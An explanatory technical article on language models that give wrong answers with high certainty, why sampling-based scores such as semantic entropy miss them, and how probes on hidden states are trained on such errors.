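# Probes trained on high-certainty hallucinations

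## What is a high-certainty hallucination, and why do sampling scores miss it?

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as fact. Often it also shows signs of uncertainty, either giving the wrong answer a low probability or giving different answers when the question is repeated. In a high-certainty hallucination, or high-certainty error, the model gives the wrong answer a high probability or returns the same wrong answer every time. Most low-compute methods for detecting hallucinations rely on signs of uncertainty, so they miss these errors.

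In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. It answered "hydrogen gas" with probability 0.98, and its other sampled answers meant the same thing. The dataset's answer is hydrogen chloride, which the model had given consistently when the question came with a different prompt. In another example, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size, named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter novel with probability 0.99.

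Two research groups have tried to catch such errors by training small classifiers, called probes, on the numbers a model computes while it processes an answer. Simhi's group is based mainly at the Technion in Israel, and the other is led by Hexiang Tan and Fei Sun at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both include high-certainty errors in their training examples.

### Hidden states, answers and probes

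A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" 0.6, "Sydney" 0.3 and "Melbourne" 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it returns "Canberra" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so ten samples would contain roughly six Canberras, three Sydneys and one Melbourne.

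A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Temperatures below 1 make the most likely answer even more likely. If two candidate answers have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.01 at temperature 0.5.

To compute these probabilities, the model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers for that token, called the hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each vector holds 4,096 numbers. A probe takes one such vector, often the one at the last token of the answer, and returns a score for how likely the answer is to be wrong. The simplest kind, logistic regression, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and maps the sum to a score between 0 and 1. With a toy hidden state of (0.5, −1, 2) and weights of (1, 0.5, 0.25), the sum is 0.5 and the score is 0.62.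 Training adjusts the probe's weights until wrong answers tend to score high and right ones low, without changing the language model.

### Token probability and semantic entropy

The most direct measure of certainty is the probability the model gave to its own answer. Simhi and colleagues use the probability of the answer's first token. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, use the geometric mean over all the tokens, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6, the square root of 0.36.

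One weakness of token probability is that a model can phrase the same answer in several ways, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" split the probability between them. Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) made it one of the best-known hallucination detectors. The method samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. A second, smaller model decides whether two answers mean the same thing by checking whether each follows from the other.

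If p(c) is the share of samples in group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

Take ten samples that split 6/3/1, as in the Australian example. The three groups contribute 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.31, 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.36 and 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23, so H is about 0.90. The maximum for ten samples, with every answer different, is ln 10, or 2.30. (Simhi and colleagues write the score slightly differently, as a plain average of −ln p(c) over the groups. That gives 1.34 for the same split.)

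Now suppose a model answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten. All the answers fall into one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0 under either formula. A model that answers "Canberra" ten times out of ten also gets 0, because the calculation doesn't take into account which answer is correct. Since entropy can't go below 0, any entropy threshold that withholds "Sydney" would also withhold every other answer the model gives.

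*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of language models in medicine, says that an answer is more trustworthy when the samples agree, and describes semantic entropy as ready for use as a safety gate. Farquhar and colleagues claimed only to detect what they call confabulations, meaning wrong answers that are arbitrary. A mistake that appears in every sample isn't arbitrary, so missing it doesn't refute their method, but it matters to anyone who uses the method as a general test of truth.

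Drawing more samples helps only a little. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.9 per draw, 15 independent draws will all repeat it about 21% of the time. With probability 0.99, the figure is 86%. Temperature matters as much as the number of draws. If the model has only two candidate answers and gives the wrong one with probability 0.9 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of 15 identical wrong answers from 21% to 83%. Consistent with this, Simhi and colleagues found more certain errors when they recomputed semantic entropy for a Mistral model at 0.5 instead of 1. Whether an error counts as certain therefore depends partly on the sampling settings.

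There is also some direct evidence that samples agree on wrong answers simply because each question has particular wrong answers that a model tends to give. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how much agreement this would produce if the samples were otherwise independent. For five recent open models, from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 families, the estimate reproduced nearly all of the agreement on wrong answers on both benchmarks they tried. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 it reproduced between 59% and 93%, but the GPT-4.1 data came from a different sampling pipeline, which may account for the difference. If so, a tenth sample is another draw from the same probability distribution and gives very little evidence about whether that distribution favours a true answer.

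### Two definitions of a certain error

The two groups mean slightly different things by "high-certainty error". Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong greedy answer that has the same meaning as all the sampled answers. They draw 15 samples at temperature 0.5. If any sample differs in meaning, they classify the error as inconsistent.

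*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) adds a condition about knowledge. It sorts wrong answers by whether the model can produce the right answer under some other prompt and whether it is certain of the wrong one. It focuses on certainty misalignment (CM), in which the model gives a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it answers correctly under a different prompt. An earlier paper from the group called this CHOKE. The hydrochloric acid answer is an example of CM. A model that has absorbed a false fact and repeats it under every prompt makes a self-consistent error but not a CM error.

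What counts as "high certainty" also depends on the measure. In one example from *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, a base Gemma model (one without instruction training) answered "species richness" where the dataset has "biodiversity". Its semantic entropy was 0, but the probability of the answer was only 0.31. It seems debatable whether this answer counts as certain, and arguably also whether it counts as a mistake.

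### Why a sampling score can do worse than chance

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.2, and two right answers score 0.4 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5 on average.

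What happens when all the wrong answers are unanimous? Every one of them has a semantic entropy of 0. Say a share p of the right answers also scores 0 and the remaining right answers score something above 0. Pair a random wrong answer with a random right one:

- with probability p both score 0, a tie, worth one half;
- with probability 1 − p the right answer has the higher entropy and looks more suspect, worth nothing.

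The AUROC is therefore p/2. If 90% of the right answers are unanimous, it is 0.45. On a test set built this way, semantic entropy can at best match chance, an AUROC of 0.5, and it does so only if all the right answers are unanimous.

This is close to what Tan and colleagues measured, with AUROCs for semantic entropy between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The formula can't produce the few values above 0.5, which require some of the errors to have scored above 0. That is plausible because the label was based on 15 samples and the score on 10.

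The low numbers are partly a result of how the test errors were selected. A score that measures spread has to fail on wrong answers chosen for having none. Selection also inflates the 0.82 to 0.92 that semantic entropy reached on inconsistent errors, since those by definition have some spread. Neither result measures how well the score does on a model's errors without this selection.

Agreement among samples is still a useful signal on ordinary mixtures of errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.96 for agreement among eight samples from Qwen3 models, on mathematics and multiple-choice science questions. Zhang and colleagues report a wider and lower range, 0.61 to 0.85. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited an on-device language model whose stated confidence averaged about 99% and was useless for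 finding errors. Consistency across five samples beat the best single-answer score by 0.19 on trivia questions and by 0.11 on school mathematics. Huang and colleagues report 0.78 for semantic entropy on base models but only 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. Their experiment centred on errors with a probability of at least 0.95, however, so selection may have affected this result as well.

A good overall score can hide a detector's failure on unanimous errors. AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so if the right answers stay the same, the score on a mix of errors is the weighted average of the scores on each type. Suppose a detector gets 0.9 on uncertain errors and 0.45, slightly worse than chance, on unanimous ones. If one error in five is unanimous, its overall score is still 0.81. If half are, the score drops to about 0.68.

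### How common are these errors as models grow?

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error for five Qwen2.5 models (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four Llama models (1 to 70 billion), all instruction-tuned. The models answered science exam questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Inconsistent errors fell clearly as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. The paper shows these counts only in charts, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

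Even if the number of self-consistent errors stays the same as models grow, it matters because these errors make up a growing share of those that remain. If a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 100 of each, the self-consistent share rises from a quarter to a half although their number hasn't changed. These totals don't show whether both models get the same questions wrong. The larger model may learn the right answer to some of them and settle firmly on a wrong answer to others that the small model only guessed at.

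Simhi and colleagues don't report results for a comparable range of model sizes. In *HACK*, they find that CM errors make up 9% to 43% of the wrong answers on questions the model can otherwise answer, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. Gemma-2-27B gave its wrong answers with about the same certainty as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more.

Huang and colleagues provide the most detailed recent counts of high-certainty hallucinations. They compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things. They counted wrong answers whose average token probability was at least 0.95.

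| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | Share of the tuned version's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 12.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 4.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 16.5% |

The last column is calculated from the reported counts. In those counts, answers that the tuned Qwen3-8B gave with a probability of 0.95 or more were wrong about a quarter of the time. The tuned models repeated 68.4% of their high-probability errors identically in ten further samples, so the probability and agreement measures identify overlapping but different sets of errors.

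Instruction training appears to matter far more here than size. Simhi and colleagues found the same effect on a smaller scale. About 20% of base Mistral's wrong answers had a certainty of 0.5 or higher, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had 0.9 or higher. The size difference between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B fits Tan's pattern, since wrong answers fell from 13,761 to 12,512 while the high-probability ones among them rose from 1,768 to 2,061. But that is one comparison within one family, and the exact figures are uncertain because a second table in the same paper gives 924 such errors instead of 1,768 for the tuned Qwen3-8B, and 92 instead of 50 for the base version. The gap between base and tuned models is large in both tables.

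Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi found that this made errors much rarer but more alike in Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. Reasoning can be switched on or off in these models, so he could compare the two modes with the same weights. He measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide, and they did so more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the rate rose from 0.30 to 0.49. On the same set, the number of problems to which the smaller model gave at least two wrong answers out of eight fell from 117 to 25. Whether reasoning increases or decreases the number of unanimous errors is still open, since Althoubi withdrew his figure for problems on which all the samples were wrong in the same way.

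There is little evidence for larger commercial systems. Althoubi cites an audit by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, even when more than 80% of its samples agreed. The audit used runs submitted by students on a graduate course, who did not log the model version, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested open models from 2026, but they studied what wrong agreement consists of, not how many questions it affects. The counts by model size all concern open models with at most 72 billion parameters answering short factual questions.

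### What a specialised probe is meant to find out

Suppose a dataset contains only questions for which a model's sampled answers all have the same meaning. Semantic entropy is 0 for every question, including those the model gets wrong. A probe takes the hidden state as its input, so it doesn't need the samples to differ. If the hidden states behind the right answers differ in some regular way from those behind the wrong ones, a probe could in principle separate them.

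Probes for correctness in general already exist. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained them on 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters and got AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They found that the probes did much better than semantic entropy on those questions, but no better on standard question answering.

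If a probe like this is trained on errors of every kind, it can score well just by detecting uncertainty, since most errors come with some uncertainty and the hidden state probably carries traces of it. The probe would then fail on the same answers as semantic entropy. Restricting the wrong examples to high-certainty errors, or adding many more of them, makes uncertainty much less useful for separating wrong answers from right ones, so the probe has to rely on some other difference, if there is one.

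Huang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that hidden states reveal confident errors. They translated Mistral-7B's hidden states at each layer into the token the model would predict at that point. Confident right and wrong answers followed almost the same course, with the prediction settling only in about the last 15% of the layers, and they conclude that the wrong answers give no early warning. However, this method only picks up the part of a hidden state that bears on the next token, while a trained probe can use any part of it. It therefore remains open whether hidden states distinguish confident errors from confident correct answers and, if they do, whether a probe has to train on such errors to learn the difference.

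## How is a training set of high-certainty errors built?

Researchers have to build a separate training set for each model, because models differ in the questions they get wrong. They run the model on thousands of questions, grade its answers and measure its certainty. Simhi's group starts from questions the model can answer and changes the prompt until some of the answers become wrong. Tan's group asks each question repeatedly in the same way and keeps the wrong answers that never vary.

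### Finding questions the model can answer

The first method goes back to *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), which separates two reasons for a wrong answer. A model that never learned the fact needs to look it up or decline to answer, while a model that learned the fact and still answers wrongly might only need a different prompt.

*HACK* uses the same test of knowledge. The prompt gives the model three example questions with their answers, then the question being tested. The model answers six times, once with greedy decoding and five times by sampling at temperature 0.5, and a program checks whether each answer exactly matches the dataset's. A question counts as known if all six answers match and unknown if none do, and the researchers set aside the rest. Exact matching is practical because they only use questions whose answers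 have at most five tokens.

For Llama-3.1-8B, 66% of TriviaQA questions were known, 31% unknown and 3% in between. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the figures were 31%, 64% and 5%. The figures for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B were within five percentage points of these. The labels were fairly stable. Simhi and colleagues relabelled 1,000 questions under eight settings, and on average two settings agreed on 92% to 94% of them. Agreement fell to about 80% when one of the prompts had no example questions.

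Six right answers out of six are limited evidence of knowledge, because a model that only leans towards the right answer can often produce them. Suppose a model has two candidate answers and gives the right one a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 this probability rises to 0.94, so five samples out of five are right 74% of the time. The greedy answer is also right, so the question then counts as known. The test can also miss knowledge, since, as Simhi and colleagues acknowledge, a model may store a fact without ever producing it.

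### Turning right answers into wrong ones

The researchers then ask the known questions again, with extra text at the start of the prompt and one example question instead of three. If the model no longer gives the right answer, they count the response as an error on a known question. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the knowledge test but the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

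The table shows how often three base models (Llama, Mistral and Gemma) got known questions wrong under each kind of prompt. The figures for the snowballing prompt, which *HACK* dropped, come from the 2024 paper.

| Prompt | What it adds | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Ordinary requests for help, or instructions to be clear and factual | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Truthful | An instruction to be accurate | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
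| Persona | A request in the voice of, say, a shy person or a bartender | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice–Bob | A story about a weak student who only needs to pass a test, with spelling mistakes | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Snowballing | Three example questions with wrong answers, such as helium for the symbol H | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

Asking for accuracy produced almost as many errors as the story about Bob. This suggests that the meaning of the added text matters little unless the text contains false answers. But the number of example questions also changed, and the knowledge test had selected questions that the model answered correctly with the original prompt, so almost any change to the prompt would expose some errors. A run with one example question and no added text would show how many errors the added text causes.

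Simhi and colleagues say that inducing errors in this way is a main limitation of their work, because errors in ordinary use may have other causes. Their certainty experiments used only the 56 "realistic" prompts, which fall into seven groups. One group, the Alice–Bob story, contains deliberate spelling mistakes, so not all of the prompts are very realistic. Four graduate students rated a handful of the realistic prompts on a scale from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading). The average was 2.56, compared with 3.60 for prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

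The method selects facts that the model gets right under one prompt but can get wrong when the prompt changes slightly, so it excludes confident errors that persist under every prompt. This seems a more important problem than the artificial wording, since real users also write odd prompts.

### Deciding which errors are certain

*HACK* measures certainty in three ways. The first is the probability of the answer's first token, after skipping filler such as "The" or "answer". The second is the gap in probability between the two most probable first tokens. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3, the first measure is 0.6 and the second is 0.3. The third is semantic entropy, calculated from ten samples at temperature 1 and one at temperature 0.1.

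Each measure needs a cut-off between certain and uncertain. The researchers assume that right answers should be certain and errors uncertain, and choose the threshold that violates this least often:

T* = the t that minimises (number of errors with certainty above t) + (number of right answers with certainty below t)

For semantic entropy, where a low value means high certainty, the comparison runs the other way.

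Suppose four errors have certainties of 0.2, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.9, and four right answers have 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95. These are the totals for some possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Errors above it | Right answers below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.47 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Any threshold between 0.45 and 0.5 gives the minimum of 1. The error with certainty 0.9 is above the threshold and counts as certain, so CM makes up a quarter of the errors.

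The best threshold depends on how many errors and right answers are used to compute the sum. Suppose a slightly higher threshold would put another 10% of the errors and 2% of the right answers below it. With 100 of each, the sum falls by 8 (10 fewer errors, 2 more right answers), so the higher threshold is better. With 50 errors and 950 right answers, which is closer to the real ratio, the sum rises by 14 (5 fewer errors, 19 more right answers), so the lower threshold is better. Simhi and colleagues use equal numbers, which gives a higher threshold and fewer CM errors, the cautious choice for a paper arguing that such errors exist.

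Even so, the threshold for "high certainty" can be fairly low. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* set it at a probability of 0.5 for base Mistral on TriviaQA, while Huang and colleagues required 0.95 for the counts in the previous section. Also, if certainty separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly, the rule either finds some certain errors or sets a threshold that many right answers fail. The existence of CM errors is therefore less surprising than their number. However, Simhi and colleagues show that the errors persist across a range of thresholds.

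### Four kinds of error

Combining the knowledge test with the threshold gives four categories:

| | Certain of the wrong answer | Uncertain of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Known question | Certainty misalignment (CM) | Hesitation |
| Unknown question | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

"Uninformed guess" is a slightly misleading name, because the category includes false facts that the model has memorised. *HACK* measures certainty only for errors on known questions, so it doesn't report how common uninformed guesses are.

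*HACK* reports that CM makes up 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions, and the share varies a lot with the measure of certainty. For base Mistral on Natural Questions, it was 39.6% by first-token probability and 20.0% by semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, it was 17.6% and 11.2%.

CM is much rarer as a share of all known questions. Mistral got about 5% of known TriviaQA questions wrong under realistic prompts. If 17.6% of those errors are CM, then CM occurs on a little under 1% of known questions. The same calculation gives between 3% and 4% on Natural Questions. These are rough estimates, since the error rates and CM shares come from runs with slightly different settings. This rarity limits the size of the training sets. Most of the models in the earlier CHOKE paper produced over 1,000 errors on known questions, of which perhaps a few hundred would be certain.

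### Do the same errors return under another prompt?

Simhi and colleagues tested whether CM errors are random fluctuations in certainty, in which case a different prompt would produce a different set of them. They measured the overlap between sets using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. If two prompts each produce 20 CM errors and 8 questions are in both sets, the similarity is 8/32, or 25%.

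When certainty was measured by first-token probability on Natural Questions, the sets of CM errors from two realistic prompts had an average similarity of 26% to 41%, depending on the model. Random subsets of the errors of the same size had an average similarity of 5% to 14%. With semantic entropy, the ranges were 13% to 27% for CM errors and 4% to 10% for random subsets. Results on TriviaQA were similar.

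The low figures for random subsets are about what one would expect. The full sets of errors from two prompts had a similarity of 30% to 50%. If each prompt produces 100 errors and 57 questions are in both sets, the similarity is 40%. If we then pick 20 errors at random from each set, we expect only about 2 questions to be in both samples, a similarity of 6%. CM errors clearly overlap more than this, with a similarity of 26% to 41%. But for sets of equal size, that means only 41% to 58% of the CM errors under one prompt are also CM errors under the other, so the label describes the combination of question and prompt at least as much as it describes the question.

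Random subsets are also a weak baseline. A model may have a similar level of certainty on a question whichever prompt it gets, in which case its least certain errors should recur too. An appendix to *HACK* compares the most and least certain errors under two prompts, the Alice–Bob story and a child's request for help with a school project. For the base models, the most certain errors had a similarity of 21% to 35% and the least certain had 18% to 29%, with gaps of only 3 to 10 percentage points for any one model and dataset. For the instruction-tuned models, the gaps were 9 to 22 points. High-certainty errors therefore seem unusually stable in instruction-tuned models, but the evidence for base models is fairly weak.

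*HACK* doesn't independently confirm the earlier papers. The similarities for high-certainty errors in that appendix match those in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* to the second decimal place, and the error rates for the truthful, persona and Alice–Bob prompts match those in the 2024 paper. All three papers come from overlapping teams using largely the same models and datasets, so I treat them as one body of evidence.

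### Checking the knowledge label by steering

Simhi and colleagues used steering to test whether the model really has the fact needed to answer a "known" question. Steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations as it computes an answer. This gives the model no new facts, so they argue that if steering corrects an error, the model must already have had the right answer.

They averaged the activations at the last token of the answer, once over right answers (F) and once over errors (H), and shifted each activation v to

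v′ = v + α(F − H)

with α = 5. If F is (0.6, 0.2) and H is (0.5, 0.4), the difference is (0.1, −0.2), and an activation of (1, 1) moves to (1.5, 0). They did this in 48 attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another, choosing the heads that best separated right answers from errors.

On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. On Natural Questions, the ranges were 7% to 23% and 2% to 7%. At least 93% of the correct answers stayed correct. The 2024 paper had found a larger difference between known and unknown questions with a simpler method. Adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of errors on known questions, but only 1% to 3% on unknown ones.

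These results show that the two groups of errors differ, but they can't confirm individual labels, since steering left most errors on known questions uncorrected. By definition, the model answers a known question correctly under a slightly different prompt, so almost any disturbance might bring the right answer back, which could also explain the difference. Steering with a random vector of the same length would test this. The steering vectors also differed, because H came from known errors in one case and unknown errors in the other. For unknown questions, F − H may partly reflect how familiar the question is instead of whether the answer is true.

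### Keeping only unanimous errors

Tan and colleagues use a shorter method that doesn't test whether the model knows the answer. The model answers each question with greedy decoding, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, compares the answer with the dataset's and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers drop the refusals. An incorrect answer counts as self-consistent if all 15 samples drawn at temperature 0.5 match it in meaning.

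They then build two datasets for each model and question source. One contains self-consistent errors and the other an equal number of inconsistent errors, and each has the same number of right answers. The amount of training data therefore can't explain a difference in a probe's performance between the two.

The paper describes matching the number of right answers, but doesn't describe matching how much their samples agree. For every error in the self-consistent set, all the samples agree. If the samples for some right answers don't, disagreement becomes a sign that an answer is right.

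Unanimity is also a noisy label. An answer that the model gives with probability p on each draw appears in all 15 samples with probability p¹⁵:

| Probability per draw at temperature 0.5 | Equivalent at temperature 1, with two candidates | Unanimous in 15 samples | Unanimous in 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 21% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 46% | 8% |
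| 0.99 | 0.91 | 86% | 61% |

An answer with a probability of 0.95 per draw has a close to even chance of being labeled self-consistent or inconsistent, so repeating the procedure would change its label about half the time. If 100 wrong answers have a probability of 0.99 and 100 have a probability of 0.90, on average 86 of the first group and 21 of the second end up in the self-consistent set, so about a fifth of that set comes from the less certain group. The other 14 and 79 go into the inconsistent set. This mixing makes the two sets more alike and probably reduces the measured difference between them.

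Drawing 50 samples would remove nearly all the answers with a probability of 0.90, but also 39% of those with a probability of 0.99. For short answers, a researcher could instead add up the probabilities of each phrasing of an answer and use the total as a continuous measure of certainty. They could then see whether a probe's performance changes gradually as certainty rises.

### Right answers that the grader marks wrong

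Grading mistakes are a bigger problem in a set of high-certainty errors than in an ordinary set of errors. Models are usually more certain of right answers than of wrong ones, so a right answer that the grader marks wrong is likely to look like a high-certainty error.

Simhi and colleagues checked 40 supposed errors by hand and found that one was essentially correct. At that rate, 25 of 1,000 supposed errors would really be right answers. If 200 of the 1,000 are above the certainty threshold, and those include 20 of the 25 right answers, then 10% of the high-certainty errors are mislabelled, compared with 2.5% of the whole set. The true rate could be quite different, since one mislabelled answer in 40 is statistically compatible with anything from almost zero to about 13%.

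The certainty experiments used additional filters to remove doubtful cases, including synonyms of the right answer, answers that share most of its words and answers within two letters of it. The filters removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors. This probably makes the remaining labels cleaner, but it also removes some real mistakes. For example, if a model answered "Iran" where the dataset has "Iraq", the filters would discard that error.

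Tan and colleagues found one disagreement between their grader and a human in 300 answers, which suggests a disagreement rate below about 2%. But that check covered grading in general, and the rate could still be higher among self-consistent errors for the reason above. Neither group reports a separate hand check of its high-certainty errors, though one would be useful and take little work.

### How the two sets of errors differ

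A false belief that a model repeats under every prompt enters Tan's set but not Simhi's. Suppose instead that a model names "Canberra" as the capital of Australia in the knowledge test, but answers "Sydney" with high probability when a child asks for help with a project. This error counts as CM. It would enter Tan's set only if Tan's prompt also produced "Sydney" every time.

Neither group reports how many of its errors would meet the other's definition, but a rough guess is possible from the counts in *HACK*. Llama-3.1-8B failed the knowledge test completely on 31% of TriviaQA questions, and passed it but answered wrongly under a realistic prompt on only about 3%. On Natural Questions the figures were 64% and 3%. So errors on unknown questions outnumbered errors on known ones by roughly nine to one on TriviaQA and twenty to one on Natural Questions. Unless models are very rarely certain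 when they lack the fact, most of Tan's self-consistent errors probably come from ignorance or false belief.

A probe could therefore learn different things from the two sets. In Simhi's set, both the right and the wrong answers come from questions that the model can answer, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting that the model lacks the fact. It might instead detect a trace of the right answer that the model didn't give. In Tan's set, a probe could do well by recognising unfamiliar topics, since models tend to know less about them. A firmly held false belief may produce neither signal. Good results on one set are only weak evidence about the other.

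### Known but wrong answers in recent commercial models

The models in *HACK* have between 7 and 27 billion parameters and date from 2024. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for a related kind of error in GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They wrote 2,925 questions, each with a description that fits two similar scientists and one further fact that rules out one of them. The model must choose between the two without searching the web. In a simplified example, it must choose whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi is the physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity.

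Two further questions, asked separately, test whether the model can recall the deciding fact about each scientist. Depending on the model and how much reasoning it did, it chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases. In 36% to 80% of those errors, it had answered both of the separate questions correctly. The 80% comes from Gemini, which made only 92 errors and recalled both facts for nearly all the questions. Among questions where the model recalled both facts, the error rate was 2% to 34%.

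More reasoning often reduced errors. On these questions, Claude's error rate fell from 19% to 3%, DeepSeek's from 34% to 6%, and GPT-5.2's from 8% to 6%. Gemini got slightly worse, but its results should be read with some caution because Gemini had also written the questions. Almost all the errors disappeared when the prompt included profiles of both scientists.

Recent commercial models still get questions wrong when they can state the relevant facts. But these aren't CM errors as *HACK* defines them. The models had to combine two facts instead of answering the same question under a new prompt, the questions were designed to mislead, and the test of knowledge was looser than six right answers out of six. Hu and colleagues don't report certainty scores for the four commercial models, but they did test semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was only 0.52 on questions for which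 the model knew both facts. They take this as a sign that the model is often confident in its errors, but the score could also be near chance if the model were equally unsure of its right answers.

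## How is a specialised probe trained?

A specialised probe doesn't need a special architecture. Researchers train it like an ordinary correctness probe and change only the examples.

### From stored hidden states to a decision

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the language model on each question together with the answer it gave, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector takes up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so all 32 layers for 2,000 answers fit in about half a gigabyte.
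2. Label each vector 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. Split the vectors into a training set, a test set and usually a validation set for choosing settings such as the layer.
4. Adjust the probe's weights until its scores on the training set match the labels as closely as possible.
5. Choose a threshold. When the model answers a new question, compute the probe's score and withhold the answer if the score is above the threshold.

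Most of the computing time goes into producing the labelled answers. Simhi and colleagues needed roughly two to four weeks on one GPU to generate all the datasets and results in *HACK*, whereas fitting a logistic regression to a few thousand vectors typically takes seconds. Running a linear probe also takes little computation, since it needs only 4,096 multiplications once the model has computed the hidden state. Semantic entropy requires the model to generate about ten extra answers to every question.

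### Logistic regression and its loss

For a hidden state h, logistic regression computes the score

s = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is the intercept, a constant that raises or lowers every score. If y is the label, the loss for one answer is

L = −[y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)]

In the first section, a probe with weights of (1, 0.5, 0.25) and no intercept gave the toy hidden state (0.5, −1, 2) a score of 0.62. The loss is −ln 0.62, or 0.47, if the answer is wrong, and −ln 0.38, or 0.97, if it is right.

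Training reduces the average loss in small steps. For each weight, the simplest method multiplies (y − s) by the matching number in the hidden state and by a small constant, then adds the result to the weight. If the toy answer is wrong and the constant is 0.1, the weights become (1.02, 0.46, 0.33), the intercept becomes 0.04, and the score rises from 0.62 to 0.68.

With 4,096 weights and only 1,000 training vectors, a probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. To limit this overfitting, researchers add a penalty on large weights to the loss, often λ‖w‖². The best value of λ depends on the data. In an Alignment Forum post, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tried a range of penalties for their linear probe. Simhi and colleagues don't report the penalty they used, which makes their probe harder to reproduce exactly.

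### Two published designs

| | Simhi and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Logistic regression | Feedforward network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units |
| Trainable numbers for Llama-3.1-8B | 4,097 | About 1.1 million |
| Token | Last | Last |
| Layer | 15 | The one with the highest AUROC on validation data |
| Wrong answers in training | CM errors oversampled to 65% | Only self-consistent errors |
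| Reported measures | CM-Score and accuracy | AUROC |

Each unit in the feedforward network's first hidden layer computes its own weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers and replaces a negative result with zero. The next two layers do the same with the previous layer's outputs. This lets the network learn patterns that no single weighted sum can capture. For example, suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 if the question asks for a person, another is 1 if the answer is a person, and the answer is wrong when the two numbers differ. Logistic regression can't separate the two matching cases from the two mismatches, but a small network can.

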